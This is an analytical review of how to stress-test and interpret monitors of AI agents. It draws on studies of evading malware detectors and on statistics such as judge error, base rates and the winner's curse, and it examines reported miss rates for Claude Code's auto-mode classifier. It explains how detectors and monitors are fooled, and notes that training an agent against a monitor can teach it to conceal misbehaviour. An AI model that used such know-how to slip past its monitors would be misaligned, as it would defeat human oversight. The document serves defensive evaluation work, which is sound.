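The closest malware counterpart to an agent monitor may be a detector that reads a record of what a program did. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies such a detector, part of a widely used commercial antivirus product. It reads a structured text report from a sandbox that lists the program's actions, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran.

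The researchers first decided which changes to a report could result from changes to a working program. An attacker could add any entry and replace most entries, but could not remove any. If a file name changed in one place, it had to change throughout the report. A learning program then searched for combinations of permitted changes that fooled the detector, and the researchers retrained it on the results for 15 rounds.

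Before retraining, attacks with up to 1,000 changes succeeded 73.8% of the time. Retraining on gradient-based attacks reduced that rate only to 72.2%. Retraining on the permitted changes reduced it to 0%, or 1.6% when the attacker could make 2,000 changes. Accuracy on unmodified reports stayed at about 99%. The final test used a new attacker trained from scratch against the retrained detector, which is much more demanding than reusing old attack samples.

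The researchers edited the reports directly instead of building and running a new program for each change. This took 45 hours on average, whereas running every modified program for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years. The shortcut depends on having the right list of permitted changes. They confirmed on a handful of real programs that the changes were possible, but did not run each of the many thousands of programs that the edited reports represented.

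They also offer a theorem that if an attacker gets a reward of 1 for each evasion and 0 for each failure, the average reward of the best possible attacker equals the share of samples that can get past the detector. If that average is 0.02, the detector is robust on 98% of samples. The theorem is true almost by definition, but nobody knows whether a trained attacker is the best possible one, so even a measured success rate of 0% doesn't guarantee that the detector is robust.

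The guarantee also covers only the listed changes. The researchers excluded rewriting the malware's source code, which could remove entries from the report. Their samples came from three malware families and ran without an internet connection, so the results may not hold for malware that depends on a remote server.

### Training on malware that does not exist

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and trains a detector on examples that don't correspond to any actual program. The method is for new malware campaigns, when a developer may have only a few samples. It takes the numbers that a trained detector computes internally to represent harmless files and shifts them in the direction that separates the new malware from harmless files. The detector then trains on the shifted numbers as if they represented malware.

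Rullo tested this on 57 malware families, giving the detector five samples of one family at a time and testing it on the next ten. The original detector caught 510 of the 570 test samples, or 89%. With synthetic examples, the total rose to 558, or 98%. The false positive rate rose too, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family.

Among 10,000 files of which 100 are malware, the retrained detector would catch about nine more malicious files than the original, but false alarms would rise from fewer than 99 to as many as 792. Some of the extra detections may occur only because the retrained detector flags more files of every kind. A fair test would lower the original detector's threshold until both versions had the same false positive rate, then measure how much malware each caught.

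Rullo's choice of families also favours retraining. The original detector caught every test sample in 34 of the 57 families, and Rullo retrained it only for the other 23, where detection rose from 170 to 218 of 230 samples. The 98% figure therefore comes from retraining only where the original detector had missed samples, but a developer facing a new campaign would not know in advance which families the detector would miss.

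Using 500 synthetic examples worked no better than using 50. Rullo concludes that variety matters more than quantity, as the text and Android experiments also suggest. A comparison with 11 conventional attacks suggests the same. For one family, retraining on five examples from one attack let the detector catch all ten test samples, while retraining on 49 examples from another attack raised the number caught only from one to four. Retraining on examples from all 11 attacks worked about as well as *Phantomware* on most families, but generating them took roughly 11 hours per family, compared with about six minutes for *Phantomware*.

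This success with unreal examples doesn't overturn Dyrmishi and colleagues' findings. The main test used new members of known malware families, which nobody had altered to get past this detector. Rullo also tested 1,961 attack samples, and the retrained detector caught 96% of them, but they had been designed to fool the original detector. An attacker who designs samples against the retrained version might get many more past it.

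### What follows for agent monitors

A developer can retrain a monitor on rewritten unsafe trajectories in the same way, but should first check that they are still unsafe. If the rewriter removed the harmful step but the trajectory is still labeled unsafe, retraining teaches the monitor to flag harmless work. The monitor will then probably have a higher detection rate on a test built from similar rewrites, but raise more false alarms in use.

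The malware results also show that a developer should test a retrained monitor on kinds of attack that played no part in its training, including new ones designed against the retrained monitor. Detectors retrained on EvadeML did very well on new EvadeML samples but missed everything from MalGAN, so testing on new trajectories from the same rewriter is not enough. The developer should also compare detection before and after retraining at the same false positive rate, and repeat the test when the agent gets new tools, because new options defeated detectors that had resisted the old ones.

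The effect of retraining an agent monitor is harder to predict, because none of these studies tried it. The text experiments come closest because they used a language model. Retraining helped that model against a similar attack, but it still misclassified most attacked texts. Those texts were reviews, tweets and news articles, and the model was much smaller than today's monitors. A monitor that reads long trajectories might learn to detect attacks more generally, or it might only learn to recognise one rewriter's style.

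In a trajectory, the closest equivalent of a conserved feature is whatever makes the action harmful. If an agent deletes something without permission, a rewritten version of the trajectory has to keep both the deletion and the lack of permission, but the rest can vary. In PDF detectors, holding a handful of such features constant gave broad protection, but those detectors had a fixed list of features to choose from. Experiments on monitors are needed to find out whether the same principle helps a monitor that reads free text.

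A developer who also controls the agent could train the agent against the monitor instead of retraining the monitor. But OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that this kind of training can teach a model to conceal its misbehaviour.

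## Does automated red-teaming overstate or understate robustness?

Automated red-teaming can do either, and different tests of one detector can err in opposite directions. The developers of Hidost, which detects malicious PDF files, greatly overstated its robustness when they simulated the strongest attack they could think of. The number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. A later automated search somewhat understated its robustness, producing working versions of 500 malicious files that all appeared to get past it. Another team then found a bug in the search software, repeated the attack with corrected code, and got 84% of their test files past the detector.

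### How EvadeML tested two detectors

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) presents EvadeML, search software built to measure how easily an attacker could evade a detector without knowing how it works. EvadeML starts with a malicious PDF that the detector catches and makes 48 randomly changed copies. It gets a score for each copy from the detector and opens the copy in a PDF reader inside a sandbox to check that it is still malicious. It replaces copies that have lost their malicious behaviour, keeps those the detector scores as most harmless, and changes them again, for up to 20 generations. The search succeeds when the detector classifies a copy as harmless but the copy is still malicious. EvadeML also saves the changes that worked and tries them on other files.

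All the malware in the study was meant to download more malware, so the researchers checked which web addresses each file tried to reach. They ran every original ten times to measure how consistent this was. On average, a file contacted the same addresses in 95% of its runs, but the least consistent file did so in only half. The researchers also tried a tool that looks for malicious code without confirming that the code runs, and it passed many changed files that would not have worked as malware.

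Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept 500. They excluded most of the others because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, and many of the rest because they already got past the Hidost classifier without any changes. They argue that this selection doesn't matter to a real attacker, who can build a test suited to their own malware. That is reasonable, but the results cover only malware that exploits one of two flaws in an old version of Adobe's PDF reader.

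The search found evasive versions of all 500 files for both detectors it attacked, Hidost and PDFrate. On one desktop computer, it took less than six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost, and spent most of that time running files in the sandbox. However, many of the evasive files for PDFrate relied on the same changes. A single change was enough to get 155 of the files past the detector, and 15 short sequences of changes were enough for 400. A developer who repaired a few features might therefore have stopped many of these attacks.

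Xu and colleagues noted that such a search can prove a detector has a weakness, but that the detector may still be weak if the search fails, because an expert might try something that random changes would never produce.

Some files that seemed to evade Hidost would not have done so without a feature-extraction error, which Tong and colleagues corrected. They put the robustness of this detector, which they call SL2013, at 16% instead of 0%. With only 100 test files, the 95% confidence interval for the 16% figure runs from about 10% to 24%. They had also trained their own copy of the detector, so the error may not account for the whole difference.

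The sandbox confirmed that the changed files were still malicious, but it could not have revealed this error, which was in the check for whether the detector had missed them. The study's main conclusion still holds, since an attack that succeeds 84% of the time is a serious problem.

### Why a detector can look too weak

The most familiar cause of understating robustness is counting samples that no longer work as successful evasions. Most of the attacks reviewed in *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (2022) came with no test of whether the changed apps still worked, so this is a common risk.

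Testers may also give the simulated attacker more access than a real one would have. EvadeML received an exact score after every attempt, which showed whether a change had helped even when the detector still caught the file. It could also make unlimited attempts, because the researchers assumed that the detector's operator would not react. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the scores would make the search much harder and perhaps infeasible.

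*Android HIV* (2018) measured how much an attacker's access can matter. Its attack got 99% of malicious apps past Drebin when the attacker knew the detector's features, had its training data and could query it, and 60% when the attacker knew only the features. A company that keeps its training data secret and blocks repeated queries would be wrong to expect the 99%, but it can't rely on secrecy either, since 60% is still most of the malware. Outsiders had also rebuilt PDFrate from its published description, using 135 of its 202 features, and their copy performed almost as well as the original.

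A third cause is testing only one part of a defence that has several. In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which the security company CUJO AI helped run, contestants modify malware to get it past detectors. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that an organiser submitted ten of the original malware files to VirusTotal, where on average 79% of the antivirus engines flagged them. The winning team's versions had evaded all three of the competition's detectors, but 62% of the engines still flagged them. A test using only the competition's detectors would have measured a detection rate of zero for those versions. Ten files are a small sample, and VirusTotal's engines can behave differently from the full products that customers install, so the exact size of the drop from 79% to 62% means little.

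Errors in the test code can have the same effect. In the 2020 competition, an organiser introduced a bug while fixing a smaller one, and for the last five days the system accepted every submission as working malware, even those that crashed. The bug came to light only after the competition, when the apparent winner explained his method. Correcting it changed who had won.

This bug and the one in EvadeML both made detectors look weaker, but bugs can also make them look stronger. The released version of the 2020 Android attack software later failed on almost every app, producing no working file. If a tester had counted those failures as detections, the detector would have seemed nearly unbeatable.

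### Why a detector can look too strong

A weak search can miss attacks that a better one would find. In their study of DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues ran two automated attacks on APIGraph, an Android malware detector. Both attacks used the same collection of apps from 2020 to 2022 and could make up to 40 queries per app.

| Queries allowed per app | Evaded by AdvDroidZero | Evaded by DroidBreaker |
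|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 66% |
| 20 | 18% | 77% |
| 30 | 27% | 82% |
| 40 | 30% | 85% |

A developer who had run only AdvDroidZero would have concluded that APIGraph stopped 70% of attacks. DroidBreaker did better with 10 queries than AdvDroidZero did with 40. It could make more kinds of changes, and it first worked out which ones affected the detector most. AdvDroidZero's success rate was also still rising when the queries ran out, a sign that the limit had stopped the search early. On an older collection of apps, the two attacks succeeded 70% and 95% of the time, so the size of the gap depends on the data.

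The 30% figure is too high as a measure of AdvDroidZero's success and too low as a measure of what a capable attacker could do to APIGraph. It counts some apps that no longer worked. After correcting for this, Scano and colleagues put AdvDroidZero's success rate at 17% and lowered DroidBreaker's from 85% to 78%. Discarding the broken apps reduces the first error in the AdvDroidZero figure but increases the second.

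EvadeML needed four rounds to get all 500 files past PDFrate, with later rounds reusing changes that had worked earlier. Stopping after the first round would have overstated PDFrate's robustness. Tong and colleagues saw a similar effect with an attack that makes malicious PDFs resemble harmless ones. The original version was mostly ineffective against a PDFrate model retrained on EvadeML's attacks. An improved version, which chose more carefully which harmless files to imitate and kept only files that still worked, got most of its samples past the same detector.

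Running a search for longer is one way to check whether it was too weak. When Tong and colleagues gave EvadeML more generations against a detector retrained on its attacks, the result barely changed, which suggests that the search had already found nearly everything it could. But detectors retrained this way still failed completely against a different kind of attack, a weakness that running EvadeML for longer would not have revealed.

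Hidost's developers also tested too narrow an attack. They assumed that attackers could only add material to a file, and they changed feature values without building PDFs. EvadeML could also delete material, and most of its evasive files combined additions and deletions. About a quarter, 761 of 2,859, contained only additions. The bug may have produced some of these, but if any were real, the developers had missed successful attacks of the kind they were looking for.

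Fixed test sets also make detectors look strong, because the attacks in them were designed to beat other detectors. In *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition*, Ceschin and Botacin (2021) describe testing their detector for the 2020 contest on 594 attack files from 2019, all of which had beaten that year's detectors. The new detector caught 89% of them. But when Ceschin and Botacin entered the attackers' side of the contest and designed files to beat their own detector and others, all 50 samples got past it.

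Their results also show how much a detection rate on a fixed test set can depend on the set's contents and the detector's settings. In a later test on a mixture of attacks from 2019 and 2020, the 2020 detector caught only 0.31%. The mixture should have consisted mostly of the 2019 files, so the newer attacks alone can't explain such a large drop, but a different threshold might.

### People against programs

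The competitions are valuable because the attackers were independent of the people who built the defences. Microsoft (2020) reports that contestants in 2019 had full access to three detectors, and several beat all three. The 2020 competition added a contest for defenders and let attackers see only whether each detector flagged a file they submitted.

To qualify, a 2020 defence had to flag at most 1% of harmless files, catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, and answer within five seconds. The organisers checked these figures on files the defenders had never seen. Each attacker then received 50 malicious Windows programs to modify, and the organisers ran the modified versions in a sandbox to check that they behaved like the originals.

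Only two teams submitted a valid defence, so the organisers added a standard detector called Ember as a third. The winner was PEberus, described in *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020). It combines several different detectors and flags a file if any one of them does, so an attacker has to evade them all. It also looks for signs that somebody has padded a file with irrelevant material, and it keeps a record of files it has flagged so that it can recognise slightly altered versions. A test that reset PEberus after every query would erase this record and make the system look weaker than it is.

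| Defence | Share of validated attack samples that evaded it |
|---|---|
| PEberus | 23% |
| Ceschin and Botacin's detector | 58% |
| Ember | 94% |

The percentages are good for comparing the three defences, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. The organisers validated a sample only after it had got past at least one defence. Attacks that failed against all three are therefore missing from the total, which raises every rate in the table. In another way, the 23% understates PEberus's weakness, because Ceschin and Botacin got all 50 of their samples past it.

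Some contestants succeeded by hiding the malicious code from detectors that examine files without running them. Another contestant's method worked on 18% of the files. A third used an automated genetic search, similar in principle to EvadeML, and got no files past PEberus. Quiring and colleagues concluded that most of the attacks relied on expert knowledge of malware, with little systematic analysis of how the detectors had learned.

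If PEberus had been tested only with that genetic search, it would have appeared perfectly robust. The comparison doesn't prove that people are generally better attackers than programs, because nobody gave the two equal time, information or queries. EvadeML's genetic search had succeeded on every file four years earlier, but it had access to exact scores and faced weaker defences. The competition does show that a defence can stop an automated attack completely and still fail against a person who approaches the problem differently.

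The contest also gives defenders less reason to rely on restricting access. Ceschin and Botacin needed only 741 queries for 150 evasions, or about five per evasion, and never saw a score. They had advantages that many attackers would lack, since one of the three detectors was their own and another was public. The query count excludes any work they did on their own computers, where they could test as much as they liked without the organisers noticing.

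### Under 0.2% of submissions, over half of the malware

The 2021 competition had six defences, all with false positive rates below 1%. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that contestants made almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade them, and that the best defences missed fewer than 0.2% of these. Yet the leading contestants each got between 25 and 32 of their 50 malware samples past all six defences, so even the best defence failed on 64% of the malware against the most successful contestant.

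These figures are compatible because they measure different things. An attacker can submit many versions of the same malware and needs only one to succeed. If an attacker tries 100 versions of each of 50 malicious programs, and the detector misses one version of each, it has missed only 1% of the submissions, but all 50 programs have got through.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.2%, an attacker would succeed with about 18% of programs after 100 attempts each, 63% after 500 and 86% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and improve their chances. But some programs may be much harder to disguise than others, and extra attempts help less with those.

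A rate per submission also depends on who took part. Ceschin and Botacin list the evasions and queries for ten contestants.

| Contestant | Evasions, out of a possible 300 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (Ceschin and Botacin) | 196 | 600 |
| Second place | 167 | 3,004 |
| Third place | 114 | 55,701 |
| The other seven together | 463 | 27,555 |

The third-placed contestant made almost two thirds of all the queries. Without that person, the total would have fallen from 86,860 to 31,159, and the rate per submission could have been much higher with no change to any detector. The rules also affected the count. Mosquera, who came second, explains in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* that contestants had unlimited queries to the detectors but had to wait an hour between sandbox checks. He had no sandbox of his own and says he wasted many queries as a result.

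The number of queries used to calculate the published evasion rate is also uncertain. The 86,860 queries in the table are probably the "almost 90,000" submissions that CUJO AI reports. But the company describes the winner's 600 queries and 196 evasions as about one query for every two evasions, which makes sense only if one file sent to six detectors counts as six queries in the 600. If the table counts queries the same way, each detector judged about 14,500 files. The best defence, which contestants evaded 162 times, would then have missed about 1.1% of them, roughly six times the published rate.

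The 64% also needs a qualification, because the top two attackers had built the top two defences. CUJO AI says that knowing their own systems gave them a slight edge, so an outsider would probably have done somewhat worse.

### Do attacks transfer between detectors?

An attack transfers when a sample designed to beat one detector also beats another. If attacks transfer easily, a developer can test a detector with samples made for a different one, and an attacker can practise on a public detector before attacking a private one. If they don't, testing a new detector with samples made for older ones will make it look more robust than it is, and combining several detectors will give good protection.

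Xu and colleagues found that evasive files can transfer well from one detector to another but barely at all in the other direction. Versions of the 500 malicious PDFs designed to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate in 388 cases, while versions designed to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost in only two. Hidost analyzes a document's structure, and changing that structure also altered many of the features PDFrate measures. The changes that evaded PDFrate mostly left the structure alone. The exact counts are unreliable because the software used had the feature-extraction bug.

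*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found little transfer in most of its tests on Windows malware. The tests used MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes; EMBER-RF, a random forest that uses calculated features; and ssdeep, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known malware. The table gives each detector's detection rate before and after the attack.

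| Attack designed for | MalConv | EMBER-RF | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% to 38% | 77% to 74% | 100% to 97% |
| EMBER-RF | 84% to 84% | 60% to 46% | 100% to 96% |
| ssdeep | 81% to 81% | 85% to 75% | 100% to 17% |

The starting rates differ between rows because the attack software could process different files for each target. For EMBER-RF, it could process only about a third of the malware. The ssdeep database already contained the original version of every file, so its 97% shows that the changed files still resembled the originals. It doesn't measure how well ssdeep would recognise new malware.

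The researchers then combined the three detectors. When at least two had to flag a file as malware, the combination caught 94% of unmodified malware and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, but it caught only 76% of malware altered to beat MalConv. When one vote was enough, it caught at least 98% of malware under every attack but also flagged 40% of unmodified harmless files, so it would have fallen far short of the competition's entry requirements.

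None of these attacks targeted the combination, so the results may overstate its robustness. Scano and colleagues did target a large group of detectors, by trying to reduce the number of VirusTotal engines that flagged each app. With only ten queries per app, they lowered the average share of engines that flagged it from 27% to 13%. Some of this drop did not come from hiding malicious code, because re-signing the apps without changing their code lowered the share to 22%.

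Attacks seem more likely to transfer between detectors that share features or training data. Mosquera relied on this in the 2021 competition. Few large collections of Windows malware are public, so he guessed that the unknown defences had been trained on them and began with detectors trained on the same collections. His second place is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove it, since he also adjusted his attacks to the defences themselves.

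### What the parallels support for agent monitors

A program that receives a monitor's exact suspicion score and can rewrite a trajectory thousands of times has more information than an agent that acts once and never learns its score. The program's success rate will therefore tend to overstate the danger from that agent, but it can understate the danger from an adversary who uses a kind of rewriting the program doesn't use.

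Genetic searches like those of 2016 and 2020 changed files at random and kept the changes that worked. Developers can now attack monitors with language models, which are more flexible because they can read about a defence and devise a new approach. The gap between people and programs seen in the 2020 competition may therefore be smaller today. But a language model can also keep producing the same few approaches, so a developer who runs it 10,000 times might only get variations on one idea.

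If a monitor misses an action that the agent's permissions would have blocked anyway, the miss does no immediate harm, so testing the monitor alone makes the whole system look weaker than it is. A second monitor is less certain to help than those permissions are. Malware detectors protected each other best when they examined different things, but two monitors may read the same transcript and be built on related language models.

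The difference between submissions and samples matters for monitors too, but failed attempts have different consequences. When a detector caught a file, contestants could try again at once, and the failure counted against them only in a tie-break. If a developer shuts an agent down at its first alarm, the agent gets only one chance, so the miss rate per attempt is the right measure. If the developer ignores the alarm, or the agent can start again, the chance of eventual success matters more. Running many copies of an agent also makes an eventual miss more likely. If 10,000 copies each make one independent attempt, a monitor that misses 0.2% of attempts would miss about 20. The attempts may not be independent, because agents that communicate, as those in the Hugging Face incident did, could learn from one another's failures.

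## How should a reported stress-test result be read?

Suppose a developer rewrites 200 unsafe trajectories and reports that its monitor missed 60 of them, or 30%. This example and its variations below are invented. The 30% could be too high or too low, and a reader needs several more numbers to tell which.

### Auditing the catches as well as the misses

If reviewers check all 200 trajectories and find that 24 of the missed ones and 16 of the caught ones are no longer unsafe, 160 valid tests remain. The monitor missed 36 of those, so its valid miss rate is 22.5%. If the reviewers instead find that 10 of the missed trajectories and 60 of the caught ones are invalid, the monitor missed 50 of 130 valid tests, or 38.5%.

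| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed and still unsafe | 36 | 50 |
| Caught and still unsafe | 124 | 80 |
| Valid miss rate | 22.5% | 38.5% |
| Miss rate if reviewers check only the misses | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Reviewers short of time may check only the misses, since those look like the failures that need explaining. In the first case they would discard 24 trajectories and report 36 misses out of 176, or 20.5%. In the second they would report 50 out of 190, or 26.3%, when the true figure is 38.5%. This kind of audit can only lower the reported miss rate, because it removes invalid misses but still counts invalid catches as successes for the monitor.

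Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in the other men. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only the positive results makes a test look more sensitive than it is. Auditing only a monitor's misses leaves the positive results unchecked instead, but this also makes detection look better.

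Reviewers who can't check everything can label random samples, as Ameur and colleagues recommend for auditing a judge, but they should sample the misses and the catches separately. Sampling adds uncertainty, but even a complete audit that finds a 22.5% miss rate across 160 valid trajectories leaves a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 30%.

Some trajectories will be hard to label, and dropping them can make the test easier. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns against removing items with uncertain labels from test data. Suppose that in the first audit, 10 of the 36 valid misses and 10 of the 124 valid catches are doubtful. Without all 20, the miss rate is 26 out of 140, or 18.6%. It would be more informative to report the range, from 17.3% if only the doubtful catches are really unsafe (26 out of 150) to 24% if only the doubtful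 misses are (36 out of 150).

The original trajectories need checking too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier jailbreak study that reported success rates above 80% on requests about political activities. They judged that one of the ten "harmful" requests in that category clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Answering those last two would not be a failure by the model, with or without a jailbreak.

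### When the judge makes mistakes

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes change the reported success rate. On average,

reported rate = sα + f(1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

They use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Both systems give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. On the other, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge's errors account for the whole 14-point difference.

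Comparing two rewriting tools could mislead a developer in the same way if one tool's style confuses the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against using the same error rates for several models by default, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly equal results.

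A correction also depends on how well the developer knows the judge's error rates, which usually come from a limited number of human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calculates confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both those labels and the test itself. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 15 used, or probably used, labels from a language model without fully checking them.

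### Why a detection rate needs a false positive rate and a base rate

After the first audit, the invented monitor has a detection rate of 77.5%. If it has a false positive rate of 1% and reads 100,000 trajectories in ordinary use, 10 of them unsafe, it will raise about 8 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be true.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and π is the base rate, meaning the share of all trajectories that are unsafe, then

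precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is 0.0001 and precision is about 0.8%. On a test set with 160 unsafe trajectories and 160 harmless ones, the same monitor would raise 124 true alarms and one or two false ones, for a precision of about 99%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms were the limiting factor in the performance of systems for detecting computer break-ins. For the invented monitor, for example, perfect detection would add only two true alarms, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would remove about 900 false ones.

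Tests of agent monitors still tend to contain far more bad trajectories than real use does. In one experiment in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 agent runs failed, and precision was 97% to 99%. The paper points out that no real deployment has such a failure rate, and that at realistic rates most alarms would be false. For the same reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that a benchmark F1 score reveals little about how a monitor performs in use. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were on safe trajectories. Those shares would be higher where unsafe trajectories are rarer than in the study.

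A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the invented example, people could find 8 of the 10 unsafe trajectories by reading about 1,000 instead of 100,000. Some research on monitoring assumes that people can review 2% of trajectories, which would be 2,000 here. But a monitor that stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt about 1,000 harmless tasks to stop 8 harmful ones.

For half of its alarms to be real, the invented monitor would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 13,000. Even if it raised no false alarms during testing, a developer would need to test it on about 39,000 independent harmless trajectories to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

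*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that a monitor's scoring scale can also make a low false-positive rate impossible. Suppose a monitor scores suspicion from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of harmless trajectories a 10. Any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 2%, so the developer can't reach a 1% rate by raising the threshold.

### The worst of many results

Automated testing makes it easy to try many kinds of attack and report the one that worked best. Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is 20% for every kind of rewriting, and a tester tries 50 kinds on 20 trajectories each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one kind will show a miss rate of 40% or more by luck. If the tester repeated that kind on 200 new trajectories, the rate would probably fall back to about 20%.

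Statisticians call this the winner's curse. One definition in *Valuing Winners* (2026) is the gap between the selected option's estimated average and its true average. The gap is likely to be larger when a tester tries more options and runs fewer trajectories for each.

A valid trajectory that gets past the monitor still proves that the monitor has a weakness, however long the search took. Selecting it from many attempts distorts only the estimate of how often the monitor fails. If a real attacker could try 50 versions of an action without consequences, the tester should report the best version's success rate for that attacker. The tester should still run the successful version again, because a language model may return a different verdict on the same text.

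Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one attack gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but the new method had 392 attempts per request and the rival had one. With 392 independent attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

They also tested repeated requests without any jailbreak. Sending each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, with its output set to be unusually random, produced at least one apparent success for 83% of requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts. A developer who tests 50 rewrites of each trajectory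 should also run the unedited version 50 times for comparison.

The usual remedy for the winner's curse is to search on one set of data and measure on another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, did this with 80 tasks in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated user. They compared three ways of organising the agent's work and ran each task twice with each. They used half of the tasks to choose the best method and look for types of task where its advantage disappeared. They then fixed those choices and repeated the comparison on the other half.

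With one model, a method that added planning and checking beat the basic agent by 3.75 percentage points (three successes in 80 runs) in the discovery half, but the difference disappeared in the other half. With a second model, a different method did best. Across both models, the researchers confirmed none of the 20 claims they had planned to test.

Failing to confirm a result doesn't prove that the effect is absent. In simulations with about as much usable data as the study had, the procedure detected a genuine ten-point drop only about 4% of the time. Xu, Sun and colleagues stress that running the same tasks more often can't replace new, independent tasks. For a monitor test, ten rewrites of each of 20 trajectories are therefore much weaker evidence than rewrites of 200 different trajectories. All versions of the same original should also stay in the same half of the data, or the second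 half won't be new data.

### Was the test new to the monitor?

A monitor may do well because it, or its developer, has already seen the test. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 leading papers on machine learning in security and found that 73% at least partly relied on information that would not be available in practice. For example, some researchers trained malware detectors on files newer than the test files. A subtler mistake is to choose the alarm threshold that gives the best result on the test data, because that threshold may not do as well on other data.

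Language models make this leakage harder to avoid because their developers often don't disclose what they trained on. Evertz and colleagues found it in 20 of their 72 papers and thought it likely in another 27. In an experiment on finding security flaws in code, they added 20% of the test data to the training data, and the F1 score rose by between 0.08 and 0.11. A monitor built on a recent model may likewise have been trained on any public collection of trajectories.

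New data can still contain an unintended clue. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. The Google Play store's address was one of the features it relied on most to recognise harmless apps, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. A reader who saw only accuracy would have missed the problem, because most of the apps were harmless and accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

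A monitor test has the same weakness if every unsafe trajectory has gone through a rewriting tool and every harmless one comes straight from real use. The monitor could score well by recognising the tool's style. Developers can check for this by putting harmless trajectories through the same tool and seeing whether false alarms increase.

The result may also apply to only one version of the monitor. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one and 16.1% on the other. Yet 53 of the 72 papers did not identify their models precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work.

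### One monitor, several miss rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) give enough detail to apply these questions to a real monitor. The last two results in the table come from the later article, and the classifier may have changed between the two articles.

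| What Anthropic or its partners tested | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in a comparison with human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | Not stated | 7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the only figure based on the agent's own misbehaviour. But with only 52 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 1,000 synthetic attempts give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but only for one kind of constructed attack.

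The 52 cases leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. OpenAI's evidence has a similar gap. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. Anthropic also used its 52 cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the classifier's result on new cases of the same kind may be somewhat worse than 17%.

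On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the false positive rate was 0.4% per action. If harmless tasks each involved 40 such actions and the errors were independent, about 15% of those tasks would have at least one false alarm. This may be acceptable in auto mode, where the agent usually just has to retry once after a false alarm. It would be a serious burden if a person had to review each false alarm.

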